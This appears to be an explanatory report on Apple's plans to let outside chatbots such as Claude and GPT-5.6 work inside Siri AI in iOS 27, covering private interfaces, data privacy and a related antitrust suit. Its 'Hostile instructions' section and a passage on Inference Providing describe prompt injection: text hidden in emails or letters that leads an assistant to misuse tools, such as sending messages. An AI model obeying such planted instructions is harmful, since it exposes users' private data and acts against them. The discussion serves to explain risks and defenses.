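The Next Web wrote that Apple had switched off the panel and the store section "on Apple's backend", meaning from its own servers. If so, Apple might be able to turn them on without releasing a new version of iOS. Google and Anthropic would still have to add support to their apps first. (The Next Web also wrote that people could use Claude and Gemini this way without downloading separate apps, but Gurman had described the chatbots as coming through apps from the App Store.)

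Gurman added that Apple had discussed the system with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including an entitlement they would need to apply for. An entitlement is Apple's permission for an app to use a restricted part of the operating system. If Anthropic added Siri support to the Claude app without getting the entitlement, iOS wouldn't connect the app to Siri, even if Apple had already accepted the app into the App Store.

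This is the best available answer to the question of approval, which Gurman left open in March. If companies have to apply, Apple can presumably reject them. It isn't known what Apple would require, or whether companies such as xAI and Meta could apply on the same terms as the three Apple had spoken to.

Anyone with the beta could check the menu, but only Gurman reported the talks and the employees' use of Extensions. In September, a developer known as pdfu found private interfaces for outside AI models in iOS 27 and macOS 27. Nicolas (2026) noted in *Siri-Unterbau* that these weren't open to the public. The interfaces are evidence, independent of Gurman's reporting, that Apple had been preparing for more than ChatGPT.

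### From the September release to iOS 27.3

At its iPhone event on September 9, Apple said it would release iOS 27 the following Monday and promised Siri AI in five more languages in October, according to Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*. Apple began testing the next update two days after the release. The table lists the main versions.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Main changes to Siri |
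| --- | --- | --- |
| June 8 | First developer beta of iOS 27 | Siri AI, the Siri app and the menu for switching to ChatGPT |
| September 14 | iOS 27 | Siri AI for the public, in English only |
| September 16 | First beta of iOS 27.2 | Five more languages for Siri AI |
| October 26 | iOS 27.2 | More languages for the public; Siri AI can recall past conversations |
| November 3 | Beta of iOS 27.3 | Developers can start connecting their apps to Siri AI |

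Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27.2 expands Siri AI to these new languages*, was surprised that Apple began testing iOS 27.2 without releasing iOS 27.1. *Apple adds more Siri AI tools in its 27.2 system updates* (Washenko, 2026) reported that Apple updated all its platforms the day the finished version came out. Siri's new memory lets users ask about a restaurant it recommended earlier, according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026).

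Siri AI also no longer suggests ChatGPT, so people who relied on Siri's suggestions now see less of outside chatbots. MacRumors' *Switch Siri AI for ChatGPT on Your Mac* (2026) attributes the change to Siri AI being better at answering questions itself.

Apple had not launched Extensions, though several headlines from these months could give the impression that it had. On the day iOS 27 came out, AppleInsider's *Siri AI is built to be replaceable by Claude or ChatGPT* (2026) reported on code in the betas that would let users swap Siri AI for an alternative, but users couldn't make the swap.

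The November headlines are easier to misread. *Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta* (Hardy, 2026) and *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (Levytam, 2026) are both about a way for apps to offer actions that Siri AI can carry out. This is part of App Intents, the Apple framework that apps use to describe their actions and content to Siri. For example, someone could ask Siri to add milk to the list in a shopping app, and Siri AI would interpret the request and use the app to carry it out. With Extensions, Claude or another chatbot would write the answer instead.

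Apple has not released the app actions to the public yet either. Developers can test them internally, and Apple will accept apps that use them into the App Store from spring 2027, according to Levytam. AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026) reported a similar wait for Siri AI to do more in Apple's own apps. So Apple's known plans for Siri run into 2027 and are about Siri AI's own abilities.

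The latest evidence on Extensions is from November 21, 2026. By then, Apple's newsroom had listed ten announcements under Apple Intelligence since September 9, and none of the headlines mentioned outside chatbots. Apple doesn't announce every feature there, but it would be odd for it to open Siri to Claude and Gemini without announcing it. iOS 27.3 had reached at least a second beta, and Apple had not said whether that version or a later one, such as iOS 27.4, would include Extensions.

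### The March and May claims, checked

In the table, "not borne out" means the software Apple had released to the public by late November, up to iOS 27.2, did not do what Bloomberg described, though later versions still could.

| Claim | Status | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot apps from the App Store can answer requests inside Siri | Not borne out | Only ChatGPT can answer, through Apple's built-in link |
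| Users choose which services work in Siri | Not borne out | ChatGPT is the only outside service on offer |
| The system covers iPhone, iPad and Mac | Undecided | Apple has not launched it on any device, but iOS 27 and macOS 27 both contain private interfaces for outside models |
| The chatbots also work with a new Siri app | Undecided | Apple released the app, but the beta offered only ChatGPT |
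| Providers can join without individual deals | Undecided | Apple has not published tools for joining, and providers would reportedly need an entitlement |
| Apple presents its new software on June 8, with Extensions expected but not certain | Borne out | Apple presented the software that day and left out Extensions |
| The App Store gets a section for compatible AI apps | Not borne out | Apple reportedly built the section but left it off |
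| Outside models can generate and edit text and images | Not borne out | ChatGPT is still the only outside option |
| Users can give outside models a different voice from Siri's | Undecided | Apple has announced new voice controls, but only for Siri itself |
| The changes arrive in autumn 2026 | Not borne out | iOS 27 and iOS 27.2 both came out without them |

Gurman's March report holds up better than the table might suggest, because he had warned that the features could change or arrive late. The May report is harder to defend on timing, because it gave autumn 2026 as the date for the changes.

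The March and May reports differed on how users would pick a service, and the beta also partly settled that question. Users can ask for ChatGPT by name or switch to it in the menu. Apple could add Claude and Gemini to the same menu without changing how it works, which fits what Gurman wrote just before WWDC.

### Why Apple might have kept quiet

In mid-June, The Next Web noted that Apple had neither confirmed nor denied that Extensions would ship with iOS 27. Apple has not explained why it left Extensions out of the keynote, so every explanation so far is an inference. Gurman offered four but said he was unsure of the reason. The Next Web gave three of those four, but it drew heavily on Bloomberg's reporting, so its agreement adds little evidence.

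One explanation is Apple's dispute with the European Union. On the day of the keynote, Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced that iPhone and iPad users in the EU would not get Siri AI with the autumn release. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law that requires large platforms such as Apple's to give rivals certain kinds of access. Apple blamed regulators for rejecting its proposals to bring Siri AI to the EU while "safely supporting other virtual assistants". Gurman theorizes that showing rival chatbots working well inside Siri could have weakened Apple's argument.

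The timing fits, but Apple could have answered the objection. Extensions, as Bloomberg described it, would pass a question to a chatbot and show the reply, much as Siri has done with ChatGPT since 2024. The European dispute is about rival assistants' access to more of Siri AI's own capabilities. Apple could also have launched Extensions only outside the EU, as it did with Siri AI on the iPhone. The dispute may have made the keynote an awkward time to announce Extensions, but it doesn't explain why Apple stayed silent in other markets for months afterward.

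Tension with OpenAI is another possible reason. By May, OpenAI was reportedly preparing legal action over the ChatGPT deal. According to Bloomberg, as cited by iClarified (2026), people had used the ChatGPT link less than either company expected, and OpenAI was recruiting Apple engineers to build competing hardware. If Apple had used its biggest software event of the year to end ChatGPT's special position, it might have made the tension worse.

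Apple may have wanted to avoid provoking OpenAI in public, but the plan would hardly have surprised OpenAI. Apple had been saying publicly since 2024 that it wanted to add other chatbots. If Gurman's account of the talks is right, Apple had even discussed Extensions with OpenAI. The Next Web also points out that a menu of chatbots might make ChatGPT more visible in Siri.

Gurman also suggested that including more AI companies would have complicated the June keynote, where Apple already had to explain its use of Google's models. This is plausible, because Apple's executives were telling reporters that Siri AI was not Gemini, and a menu offering Gemini inside Siri would have made the distinction harder to follow. This reason should have mattered less by November, after Apple had had five months to explain the difference.

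The best-supported explanation is that Apple wanted to introduce its own assistant before offering rivals alongside it. Siri AI was not ready for a side-by-side comparison in June. Gurman tested the beta that week and found slow responses, canceled queries and misunderstood requests, and Federighi called its ability to carry out tasks "experimental". Apple was also admitting users through a waitlist. Someone waiting on a slow answer from Siri AI might well have switched to Claude if it had been in the menu.

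Apple's later changes also fit a plan to get people used to its own assistant before offering them alternatives. Apple stopped Siri from suggesting ChatGPT, then gave Siri AI more languages and a memory of past conversations, and began testing actions in other companies' apps. But these changes would also make sense if Apple had lost interest in Extensions, and nothing it has said rules that out.

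Apple may not have wanted to promise a feature it might not deliver on time, though Gurman didn't list this explanation. In May it had settled a lawsuit over Siri features it had advertised long before they were ready. Extensions would also depend on Google, Anthropic and others updating their apps, which Apple can't schedule. No direct evidence supports this explanation, and if Apple employees really had been using Extensions for months, Apple's own part of the work was probably well advanced.

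## How would an outside model plug into Siri?

On September 13, 2026, the day before Apple released iOS 27, the developer known as pdfu posted videos of two outside AI models working with Siri. In one, Siri passed requests to Claude, much as it does to ChatGPT. In the other, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 took the place of the model on Apple's servers, and Siri presented the answer as its own.

The videos relied on two private interfaces in iOS 27 and macOS 27. pdfu says they let apps "add Siri Extensions and replace Siri AI's server backend". Model Delegation lets an app add an extension, which gives people another chatbot to ask, while Inference Providing lets it replace the server model that Siri AI itself runs on.

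### Model Delegation

With Model Delegation, Siri stays in charge and treats the outside model as a separate chatbot. Claude appears as an extension in the same way as ChatGPT, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026). Kolacz (2026), in *Czy Siri AI można całkowicie zastąpić przez Claude'a lub ChatGPT?*, describes the demonstration, which took place on a Mac:

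1. The developer opened the "Search or Ask" bar and picked Claude from the "Ask…" menu, where ordinary users find only ChatGPT.
2. With the Claude extension on, the developer told Siri to ask Claude to create a reminder.
3. Claude interpreted the request and passed the task back to Siri.
4. Siri created the reminder in Apple's Reminders app.

This goes further than the 2024 ChatGPT integration, because a single request to Claude led to a new reminder. Siri created the reminder, so Claude had no control over the Reminders app.

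It isn't clear whether Claude sent Siri back a precise command or an ordinary sentence that Siri had to interpret again, which would leave more room for mistakes. Kolacz infers that Claude returns any task that needs one of Apple's system functions. TechSpot's *A hidden feature suggests Apple might let you replace Siri with Claude* (2026) adds that Siri took over because system apps raise privacy concerns. Both explanations are plausible, but each is based on one reminder.

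Claude also made a CSV file, a simple table that spreadsheet programs can open. Siri AI can't create these files itself. Nicolas points out that Claude completed this task without returning it to Siri.

Neither example shows whether Claude could get information from Siri. To answer "When is Mom's flight landing?", Claude would need Siri to search the user's messages and send back what it found. Creating a reminder only requires Claude to send information to Siri.

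### Inference Providing

Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. Inference Providing lets another company's model do this in place of Apple's server model, while the user keeps talking to Siri.

The outside model can then use Siri's tools. A language model can't open Mail or send a message by itself, so the software around it supplies a list of tools, describing what each one does and what information it needs. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request that names the tool and provides that information. The software runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next step.

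In the demonstration, pdfu asked for emails on a certain topic, a summary of them with any action points, and a message to someone in the contacts list. The published accounts don't list each tool call, but the task would have gone roughly like this:

1. Apple's software sent GPT-5.6 the request, the planning instructions written for Siri's own model, and the definitions of the available tools.
2. GPT-5.6 issued a tool call to search the user's mail.
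3. Apple's software ran the search and returned the matching emails.
4. GPT-5.6 summarized them and issued further calls to find the contact and send the message.
5. Apple's software sent the message through the Messages app.
6. GPT-5.6 wrote a closing answer, which Siri presented.

Kolacz reports that the answer also appeared in the logs on OpenAI's web platform. This is good evidence that GPT-5.6 generated the answer, and it shows that information left Apple's systems.

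Apple's software performs the final action in both Inference Providing and Model Delegation. Under Inference Providing, though, GPT-5.6 planned the whole task, choosing what to search for, reading private emails, picking the recipient and writing the message. TechSpot describes the outside model as processing a task and handing it to Siri to carry out, which is accurate but incomplete because it makes the two methods sound almost the same.

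This gives the provider far more responsibility. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer but can't easily take back a message sent to the wrong person. An email could also contain text meant to trick the model into misusing its tools, a known problem with AI agents. Apple could limit the damage by blocking some calls or asking the user to confirm them. It's unclear from accounts of the demonstration whether Siri asked the user before sending the message.

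People might also not know whom to blame for a mistake, since the reply would come in Siri's voice. The disclaimer Apple reportedly planned for outside models is easy to understand when Claude answers under its own name, but harder when everything on the screen looks like Siri.

| | Model Delegation | Inference Providing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role of the outside model | An extra chatbot alongside Siri AI | A replacement for Siri AI's server model |
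| How a request reaches it | The user picks it from a menu or names it | Apple's software sends it requests meant for the server model |
| What it receives | The request that Siri passes on | The request, Siri's planning instructions, tool definitions and the results of tool calls |
| Who plans actions in apps | Claude interpreted the request, then returned the task to Siri | The outside model |
| Who carries them out | Siri | Apple's software, in response to tool calls |
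| Model in the demonstration | Claude | GPT-5.6 |

Even Inference Providing would replace only the server model in Siri AI. Apple's smaller models would presumably still handle simpler requests on the phone, and the tools, voice and app would remain Apple's too. Headlines about swapping out Siri AI slightly overstate the change.

Apple would have much more to lose from Inference Providing than from Model Delegation. If Apple offered only Model Delegation, it could keep most of the advantage Viticci sees in Siri AI's access to personal information and apps. With Inference Providing, a stronger model from a rival could have the same access.

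### App Intents and entitlements

Apple's *What's new in iOS 27* lists two main kinds of description that apps can give Siri through App Intents. Entity schemas describe an app's content, such as the items on a shopping list, and add it to an index that Siri can search. Intent schemas describe actions, such as adding an item. Developers don't have to predict the words people will use, because Siri matches the request to the action.

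Apps can also tell Siri which item each part of the screen shows. Someone looking at a list of hotels could then ask about "the second one" without naming it.

The third developer beta of iOS 27, released in July, contained an early example. *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps in the latest developer* (Lovejoy, 2026) reports that Siri AI could tell users the remaining charge in some electric cars, using data from the carmakers' apps. It worked for two testers but not for Lovejoy's colleague.

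The Model Delegation interface is part of the App Intents framework, so a chatbot app would probably offer to answer questions much as a shopping app offers to add milk to a list. App Intents also determines what Siri can do in other apps. If Apple passed those actions to a replacement model as tools, the model could do more each time another app added support for the framework.

The first release of Siri AI worked with only a limited set of app types. The iOS 27.3 beta removes that limit for developers testing it (Viticci, 2026, *Siri AI's Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious*). In one of Apple's examples, someone asks Siri to send details of their favorite sneakers to their partner in a messaging app. Siri finds the sneakers in one app, identifies the partner, looks them up in Contacts and sends the details through another app.

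Apps can help with requests like this by supplying "skills", written instructions about which actions to use, in what order, and what to avoid. Viticci found that Siri's planning software first gets only a list of skills with short descriptions, and can load the full instructions when it needs them. Apple uses a published format for skills that isn't specific to Siri. A replacement model could probably follow these skills too, though pdfu's demonstration came before this beta and didn't test that.

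To work inside Siri, a chatbot app would need an entitlement as well as support for App Intents. Kolacz writes that Apple has not opened the Model Delegation entitlement to other companies. Gurman reported in June that Apple had discussed an entitlement with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This may well be the same one, but neither account gives enough detail to be sure.

The published accounts don't describe how Apple might grant access to Inference Providing. Apple would have good reason to be stricter there, since the provider's model could read a user's email and send messages.

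### What Apple offers developers publicly

Developers can already use outside models through Apple's Foundation Models framework, but only inside their own apps. Apple created the framework to give apps access to the on-device model behind Apple Intelligence. In iOS 27, it also works with Claude, Gemini and any other model that meets the requirements of Apple's published LanguageModel protocol.

Apple's June conference session for model providers, *Bring an LLM provider to the Foundation Models framework* (2026), explains how this works. If a recipe app uses Claude to suggest dinners, the app sends the user's question to the framework, and code supplied by Anthropic translates it into the form Claude expects. The same code translates Claude's answer back and passes it to the app as it arrives.

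The framework keeps a record of the conversation that separates the developer's instructions, the user's prompts, the model's reasoning, its tool calls, their results and its responses. All models use this format, so the developer could replace Claude with Gemini or Apple's own model without rebuilding the rest of the app.

Claude could use tools here too, but the developer would choose them. The recipe app might let Claude search the user's saved recipes, but that wouldn't give Claude the tools Siri uses to search Mail or send messages. Providers can also run tools such as web search on their own servers and send the app just the answer, the answer with citations, or the full search results.

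Apple said in June that Anthropic and Google would soon release packages for the framework, and Anthropic has since documented its own. According to Anthropic's *Apple Foundation Models*, requests go straight from the app to Claude, and Apple doesn't see the questions or the answers. Anthropic charges the developer its usual rates. Apple lets small developers use its server model for free, as long as their app has had fewer than two million first-time downloads.

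These tools are separate from Extensions, even though Apple names Claude and Gemini in its guide to iOS 27. Siri plays no part when the recipe app sends a question to Claude. The framework shows that Apple has a working way to exchange prompts and tool calls with competing models. A similar method would be useful for replacing Siri's server model, but it isn't known whether Inference Providing uses the same protocol.

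Apple has also opened CarPlay to chatbots. 9to5Mac reports that iOS 26.4, released in March, lets them connect once their developers update the apps.

### What the demonstrations can and can't show

A working demonstration is better evidence than a name in unfinished software. In early 2025, the word "Google" in an Apple update led people to expect Gemini in Siri, but it didn't come. The September videos showed outside models completing tasks through interfaces that Apple had already built, which takes more engineering than adding a name to a list.

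The videos don't show how often the tasks fail, how much preparation they needed, or whether Anthropic or OpenAI was involved. TechSpot noted that Apple had yet to confirm a "tie-up" over GPT-5.6, but pdfu's choice of that model doesn't imply that Apple and OpenAI had an agreement.

Several outlets covered the discovery, but all relied on pdfu's posts, so their articles add little evidence. Some also made claims that went beyond the evidence. Kolacz wrote that the code confirmed a system Apple had announced at WWDC, but Apple had announced no such system. TechSpot wrote that, because of the EU's Digital Markets Act, it was "only a matter of time" before Apple opened Siri. The law may have influenced the design, but the code can't show why Apple wrote it or whether Apple will release it.

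Model Delegation has the stronger case for a public launch. It matches the system Gurman described in March, and he separately reported that Apple had built a settings panel for it and left it switched off. People already use the "Ask…" menu to reach ChatGPT, so Apple could add Claude without changing much about how Siri works.

Inference Providing has no similar support. Gurman described chatbots that users could call on and outside models for writing and images, but not a replacement for the model that runs Siri AI. Apple could also have built the interface for its own tests. It compared several companies' models before choosing Google's, and its engineers would have wanted an easy way to try different models with the same instructions and tools. There is no direct evidence that Apple used Inference Providing for this, but that use would explain the interface even if Apple never meant to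 let users replace Siri's model.

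## What happens to a user's data when Siri passes a request on?

Suppose someone has a letter from a hospital open on their iPhone and asks Siri to explain it. The explanation might come from the phone itself, from Apple's servers, or from ChatGPT if Siri passes the letter on. Different rules for handling the letter apply in each case. The table assumes that the user has not agreed to share Siri recordings with Apple.

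| | On the device | Private Cloud Compute | ChatGPT without an account | ChatGPT with a linked account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What leaves the phone | Some data about the request, but not the letter | The question and the text needed to answer it | The question, the letter and details such as country and language | The same, under the user's ChatGPT account |
| Who can read the letter | Nobody else | Nobody, by design, including Apple and Google | OpenAI, while it answers | OpenAI |
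| How long it lasts | Siri's history stays on the phone | Until the server has answered | Until OpenAI has answered, unless a law requires more | As long as the account's settings allow |
| Whether it may train a model | No | No | No | Yes, unless the user turns this off |

### What Apple learns from a request

Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated October 26, 2026, says that even when the phone answers a request by itself, the company stores the request's category and whether Siri completed it. Apple also stores technical details of the device and, if the user allows it, an approximate location. It may keep all this for up to two years and use it to improve Siri. The data carries a random identifier that changes several times an hour and isn't tied to the user's Apple Account.

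A request to Siri AI may leave the phone. Apple writes that Private Cloud Compute analyzes requests to find the best way to respond, which may be on the device. People who leave Siri AI off avoid Private Cloud Compute when talking to Siri, but no setting keeps all of Apple Intelligence on the device. An Apple product manager confirmed that there is no such setting in *Apple Intelligence Management*, a thread on the company's developer forum, and suggested turning off individual features.

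When a Siri request needs current information from the web, however, Apple stores the query by default and uses it to improve Search and Siri. Users can stop this by turning off "Help Apple Improve Search" in Settings. Welch reported that Federighi told reporters in June that requests are "never stored" and "never accessible to anyone". That matches Apple's terms for Private Cloud Compute, but it isn't true of every Siri request.

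Apple has also started asking users for data to train its models. Miller (2026) reported in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* that people who turn on Siri AI see a screen with two choices, "Share Audio and Text" and "Not Now". Apple already collected such data from people who agreed, but it now also uses the data to train its Foundation Models. Apple states on an undated support page that it does not train these models on "user interactions", but this is no longer true for people who agree to share.

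If users opt in, Apple may collect what they say and type to Siri, along with their conversation history in the Siri app. *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026) quotes AppleInsider, which couldn't tell whether the "review personnel" who may look at the data work for Apple or for a contractor. Under the older program for improving Siri and dictation, Apple promises that only its own employees listen to audio, but it doesn't promise the same for transcripts.

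### How Private Cloud Compute is meant to keep its promises

Companies that process data on their servers usually ask customers to trust a policy. They could read the data, but they undertake not to. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute so that it would have to change the software to break its promise, and outsiders could notice the change. Apple lists five requirements for the system:

- **Stateless computation:** the server uses the data to answer the request and then keeps none of it.
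- **Enforceable guarantees:** the technology has to impose the limits, so that they don't depend on staff following rules.
- **No privileged runtime access:** Apple's engineers have no special way into a running server, even to fix a fault.
- **Non-targetability:** an attacker can't pick out one person's requests without attacking the system much more widely.
- **Verifiable transparency:** researchers can check that the servers run the software Apple has published.

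The iPhone sends the hospital letter only after the server provides cryptographic proof that it is running software Apple has approved. Apple also publishes this software, supplies tools for studying it, and lets researchers test live servers in a research mode.

This makes secret changes much harder, but users still need some trust. Apple publishes binaries, the finished programs, which are harder to study than the source code that programmers write. The quality of the inspection also depends on the researchers who choose to do it, and the software could still contain a mistake that nobody has found.

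Apple built its models with Google's technology, but this doesn't give Google access to users' data. A model is essentially a large file of numbers and can't send data back to the company that made it. Access to the data depends on who controls the computer the model runs on, and Apple's largest model runs on machines that Google owns.

Apple and Google address this with confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted and isolated even while the machine processes it. Google uses security features in Intel processors and NVIDIA chips for this, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). Apple and Google also wrote open-source software for the host machines so outsiders can inspect that layer too.

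Besides relying on the chips, Apple keeps a record of all the Google hardware in the system. Entries can be added to this record but not removed. For parts that could leak user data, Apple requires the software to be verified by technology from at least two independent suppliers, so compromising one supplier shouldn't be enough to defeat the check.

Apple wrote in June that the Google machines would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" over the summer, so the first people to test Siri AI used it before all the protections were in place.

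None of this covers ChatGPT. OpenAI's servers have to read the letter for ChatGPT to explain it, so the user depends on what OpenAI has agreed to do.

### The rules for ChatGPT

The latest version of Apple's terms for the ChatGPT extension is dated December 12, 2025, before Siri AI existed. It still describes Siri suggesting ChatGPT, which Siri AI no longer does, but Apple's October 2026 terms for Siri still refer to the extension terms.

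With each request, OpenAI receives the question and any attachments, plus the user's time zone, country, language, device type and the feature in use. Apple hides the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, but passes on a general location derived from it. The May 2025 version of Apple's terms mentioned the location but not the other details. Apple may have started sending more data since then, or it may only have described the same data more fully.

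If the user hasn't linked a ChatGPT account, OpenAI may use the data it receives only to answer the request. It may not train models on that data, and may not store it unless the law requires it. OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple’s integrations* confirms these limits. If the user continues the conversation in ChatGPT's app or website, OpenAI's general privacy policy applies instead.

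The legal exception came up in 2025, when a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT data that it would normally have deleted within 30 days. 9to5Mac reassured Apple users by citing OpenAI's statement that the order didn't affect business customers whose data it never stored. That reasoning is sensible, but the statement was about those customers and not about Siri.

A user who links an account, for example to get the better model on a paid plan, gives up the stricter rules that apply to requests made without an account. OpenAI may log the letter, save the exchange in the user's chat history and use both for training. The user can prevent training by turning off "Improve the model for everyone" in the settings. People with business accounts get the privacy terms of their employer's contract.

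Even when OpenAI can't keep a copy of a request, Apple may store the recording and transcript of what a user asked ChatGPT through Siri if that user has opted in to Improve Siri and Dictation, according to Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*. Apple may keep these for up to two years, and longer if a reviewer has looked at them. It records only limited information about ChatGPT's reply, such as its approximate size.

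### What is known about other providers

No one has published data rules for Claude, Gemini or any other chatbot in Extensions. Gadget Hacks' *iOS 27 Apple Intelligence* pointed this out before the June keynote, and Apple has published no rules since.

The ChatGPT rules came from an agreement between Apple and OpenAI. Gurman reported that Extensions would spare Apple such individual deals, so Apple would need another way to impose similar limits. It could make those limits a condition of the entitlement that providers would reportedly have to apply for. If it doesn't, Apple's existing Siri terms would probably govern, and under those terms an outside app's own terms and privacy policy apply when Siri interacts with it. If someone sent the hospital letter to Claude, the handling of their data would then depend on Anthropic's policy and their own account settings.

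Apple's existing products offer precedents for both approaches. When people use Google Search from the iPhone's camera, Google's privacy policy applies, although Apple hides their IP address. In Xcode, its app for programmers, Apple has general terms for outside models and extra ones for ChatGPT, according to its *Intelligence in Xcode & Privacy*. Apple could write similar terms for Siri.

The App Store's rules would protect users only a little. *Apple’s new App Review Guidelines clamp down on apps sharing personal data* reports that since November 2025, apps have had to disclose when they share personal data with "third-party AI". Apple wrote the rule for apps that send their users' data to another company's model. The rule doesn't obviously limit what Anthropic may do with a letter that Siri passes to Anthropic's own app.

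In terms dated September 14, 2026, Apple describes a report that users can turn on and export. It lists the requests their device has sent to Private Cloud Compute, and also covers requests to "Apple Intelligence Extensions". ChatGPT is the only such extension today, but if Claude or Gemini became extensions, users could check requests to them in the same way.

### When the assistant shares too much

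Siri AI can access far more of a user's data than the ChatGPT extension receives. The new Siri is more useful, but this comes "at the cost of deeper access", according to *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access in iOS 27* (Klosowski, 2026), a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

A privacy problem would arise if Siri added some of that data to a request for an outside chatbot. Suppose the user asks Claude to draft a reply to the hospital. Siri could improve the draft by including earlier emails, dates from the user's calendar and a text to their sister about the diagnosis. All of it would then go to Anthropic, and the sister would have had no say. It isn't known whether Extensions would let Siri do this.

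Limiting the data sent with a request is the most reliable defense, because a provider can't store or leak what it never received. Apple says Apple Intelligence is designed to pick out only the data a model needs. But software has to make that selection, and even one screenshot can include an unrelated notification. A strict limit also makes the chatbot less useful for personal questions.

Permission prompts help if they show what will be sent. According to OpenAI, people who use Siri AI can't turn off the confirmation prompt for ChatGPT, which should prevent most accidental hand-offs. But a user who agrees to "use ChatGPT" hasn't necessarily approved sending it five particular emails. People also tend to stop reading prompts they see every day. Apple would need to show users the material itself, and ask rarely enough that they still read the prompt.

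Users may struggle to work out what these features do with their data. When EFF looked into how AI features on phones handle messages from secure chat apps, it complained of "poor documentation and weak guardrails" and couldn't answer some of its questions.

### Hostile instructions

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can't always distinguish them. In an attack called prompt injection, someone exploits this by hiding instructions in an email or document that an assistant is likely to read. Private Cloud Compute doesn't prevent this, because it protects data from whoever runs the servers, not from a model that follows the wrong instruction. Siri AI therefore faces this risk even without an outside model.

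The possible damage depends on what the model can do. If the hospital letter contained hidden instructions, ChatGPT in its present form might give a misleading explanation, but it couldn't open the user's mail. With Model Delegation, a chatbot that followed such instructions could hand Siri a task the user never wanted. The risk is greatest with Inference Providing, where the outside model can both read private messages and request that Siri send one.

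An outside model makes the problem harder for Apple to manage. Apple can test its own models against known tricks and correct them when they fail. But it can't retrain Claude or GPT-5.6, and a provider could change its model after Apple tested it.

A permission prompt before the hand-off offers little protection here, since the user would see a harmless question about a letter and agree. A prompt just before Siri acts is much more useful, because the user may well notice a problem if Siri shows the recipient and the full message. This works less well for a task with many steps, and it comes too late if the private data has already gone to the provider.

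Apple can also cut off some sources of hostile text. KNTS, in *Apple is making Siri AI say no more clearly*, reports that in the second beta of iOS 27, Apple instructed Siri AI to refuse requests to summarize a pasted link. Siri already couldn't read such pages, and Apple didn't explain the new wording, but the restriction keeps their text away from the assistant. Hostile text can still arrive through emails and messages, which Siri AI needs to do its job.

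### Who answers for a mistake?

If the user asks Claude for a reminder about the hospital appointment and Siri sets it for the wrong day, Claude may have misread the letter, or Siri may have misinterpreted Claude's reply. Apple could point to Anthropic's terms and to the disclaimer Apple reportedly planned for outside models, while Anthropic could reply that Apple's software created the reminder. No published rule for Extensions settles which company is responsible.

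Good privacy makes such a dispute harder to resolve. If Private Cloud Compute keeps nothing and the provider deletes the request, neither company can reconstruct what happened. The user might have Siri's history and the exportable report, but the report helps only if they switched it on beforehand. The user would need to know which company's software chose each action, and Apple doesn't say that it records this.

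The separate voices that Gurman reported would make it clearer which assistant was answering. Apple already shows an indicator when ChatGPT or Private Cloud Compute handles a request, but Gadget Hacks notes that it is easy to miss. A different voice would be harder to miss, at least for people who speak to Siri instead of typing. But they would hear it only after the provider had received the letter. The voice would also identify only the source of the answer, so it wouldn't help the user find out whether Claude or Siri had got the date wrong.

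## Was ChatGPT's place in Siri ever exclusive?

ChatGPT has been the only outside chatbot in Siri since December 2024, but there is no public evidence that Apple promised OpenAI exclusivity. In September 2025, Apple told a federal court that the agreement was "expressly not exclusive", according to MLex (2025), a legal news service. Outsiders can't check the wording because the companies have never published it.

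News reports often called the arrangement exclusive anyway. JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit* referred to an "exclusive ChatGPT integration", and MacRumors' *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss xAI Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Deal* used similar wording. The description is accurate if it means only that Siri worked with no other chatbot. JURIST also wrote that ChatGPT had "exclusive access to Siri prompts", which overstates its access, because Siri answered many requests itself without sending them to ChatGPT.

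### What would make the deal exclusive?

In US antitrust law, exclusive dealing means an agreement that keeps a company from working with its partner's rivals. A company with only one partner may have no such agreement and may simply not have added a second. Exclusive agreements can be illegal if they shut rivals out of a large enough part of the market.

A contract could have nearly the same effect as an outright ban if it let Apple add Gemini to Siri but made it pay OpenAI a huge penalty for doing so. Apple's lawyers acknowledged that exclusivity can work this way. In a November 2025 filing summarized by MLex (2025), they wrote that the earlier cases all involved "provisions that demanded exclusivity expressly or in practice".

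The evidence suggests that Apple was free to add other chatbots. Gurman reported in June 2024 that the deal wasn't exclusive, and Federighi talked about adding Gemini on the day Apple announced it. The statement in court carries more weight than either, because Apple's lawyers would have taken a serious risk by misdescribing the contract. The other side in a lawsuit can usually demand it during discovery, when each party has to hand over relevant documents.

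The reported finances also suggest that ChatGPT's place in Siri wasn't exclusive. OpenAI wasn't paying Apple a fee that Apple might lose by adding a competitor, and Apple could have taken a share of Claude or Gemini subscriptions just as it did with ChatGPT's. The contract might still have given OpenAI a lesser advantage, such as a few months' head start, but no evidence of such a term has come out.

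### The lawsuit

Elon Musk's social media company, X Corp., and his company behind Grok, xAI, sued Apple and OpenAI in Fort Worth, Texas, on August 25, 2025. PBS's *Elon Musk sues Apple and OpenAI alleging they are stifling AI competition* reports that the complaint followed a threat Musk made two weeks earlier, when he accused Apple of favoring ChatGPT in its App Store rankings.

In their complaint, X Corp. and xAI put Apple's share of US smartphones at 65% and OpenAI's share of generative AI chatbots at 80%, according to JURIST. They argued that the Siri deal illegally restrained trade and that Apple and OpenAI had conspired to monopolize both markets. They wanted a permanent court order against the alleged conduct and damages of three times any loss they proved.

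The theory about chatbots was that if Siri sent questions only to ChatGPT, OpenAI could train on them to improve its product. It could then attract more users and collect still more questions, while Grok would fall further behind. In *OpenAI mocks Musk's math in suit over iPhone/ChatGPT integration*, Belanger (2025) describes this as an alleged "monopoly on prompts".

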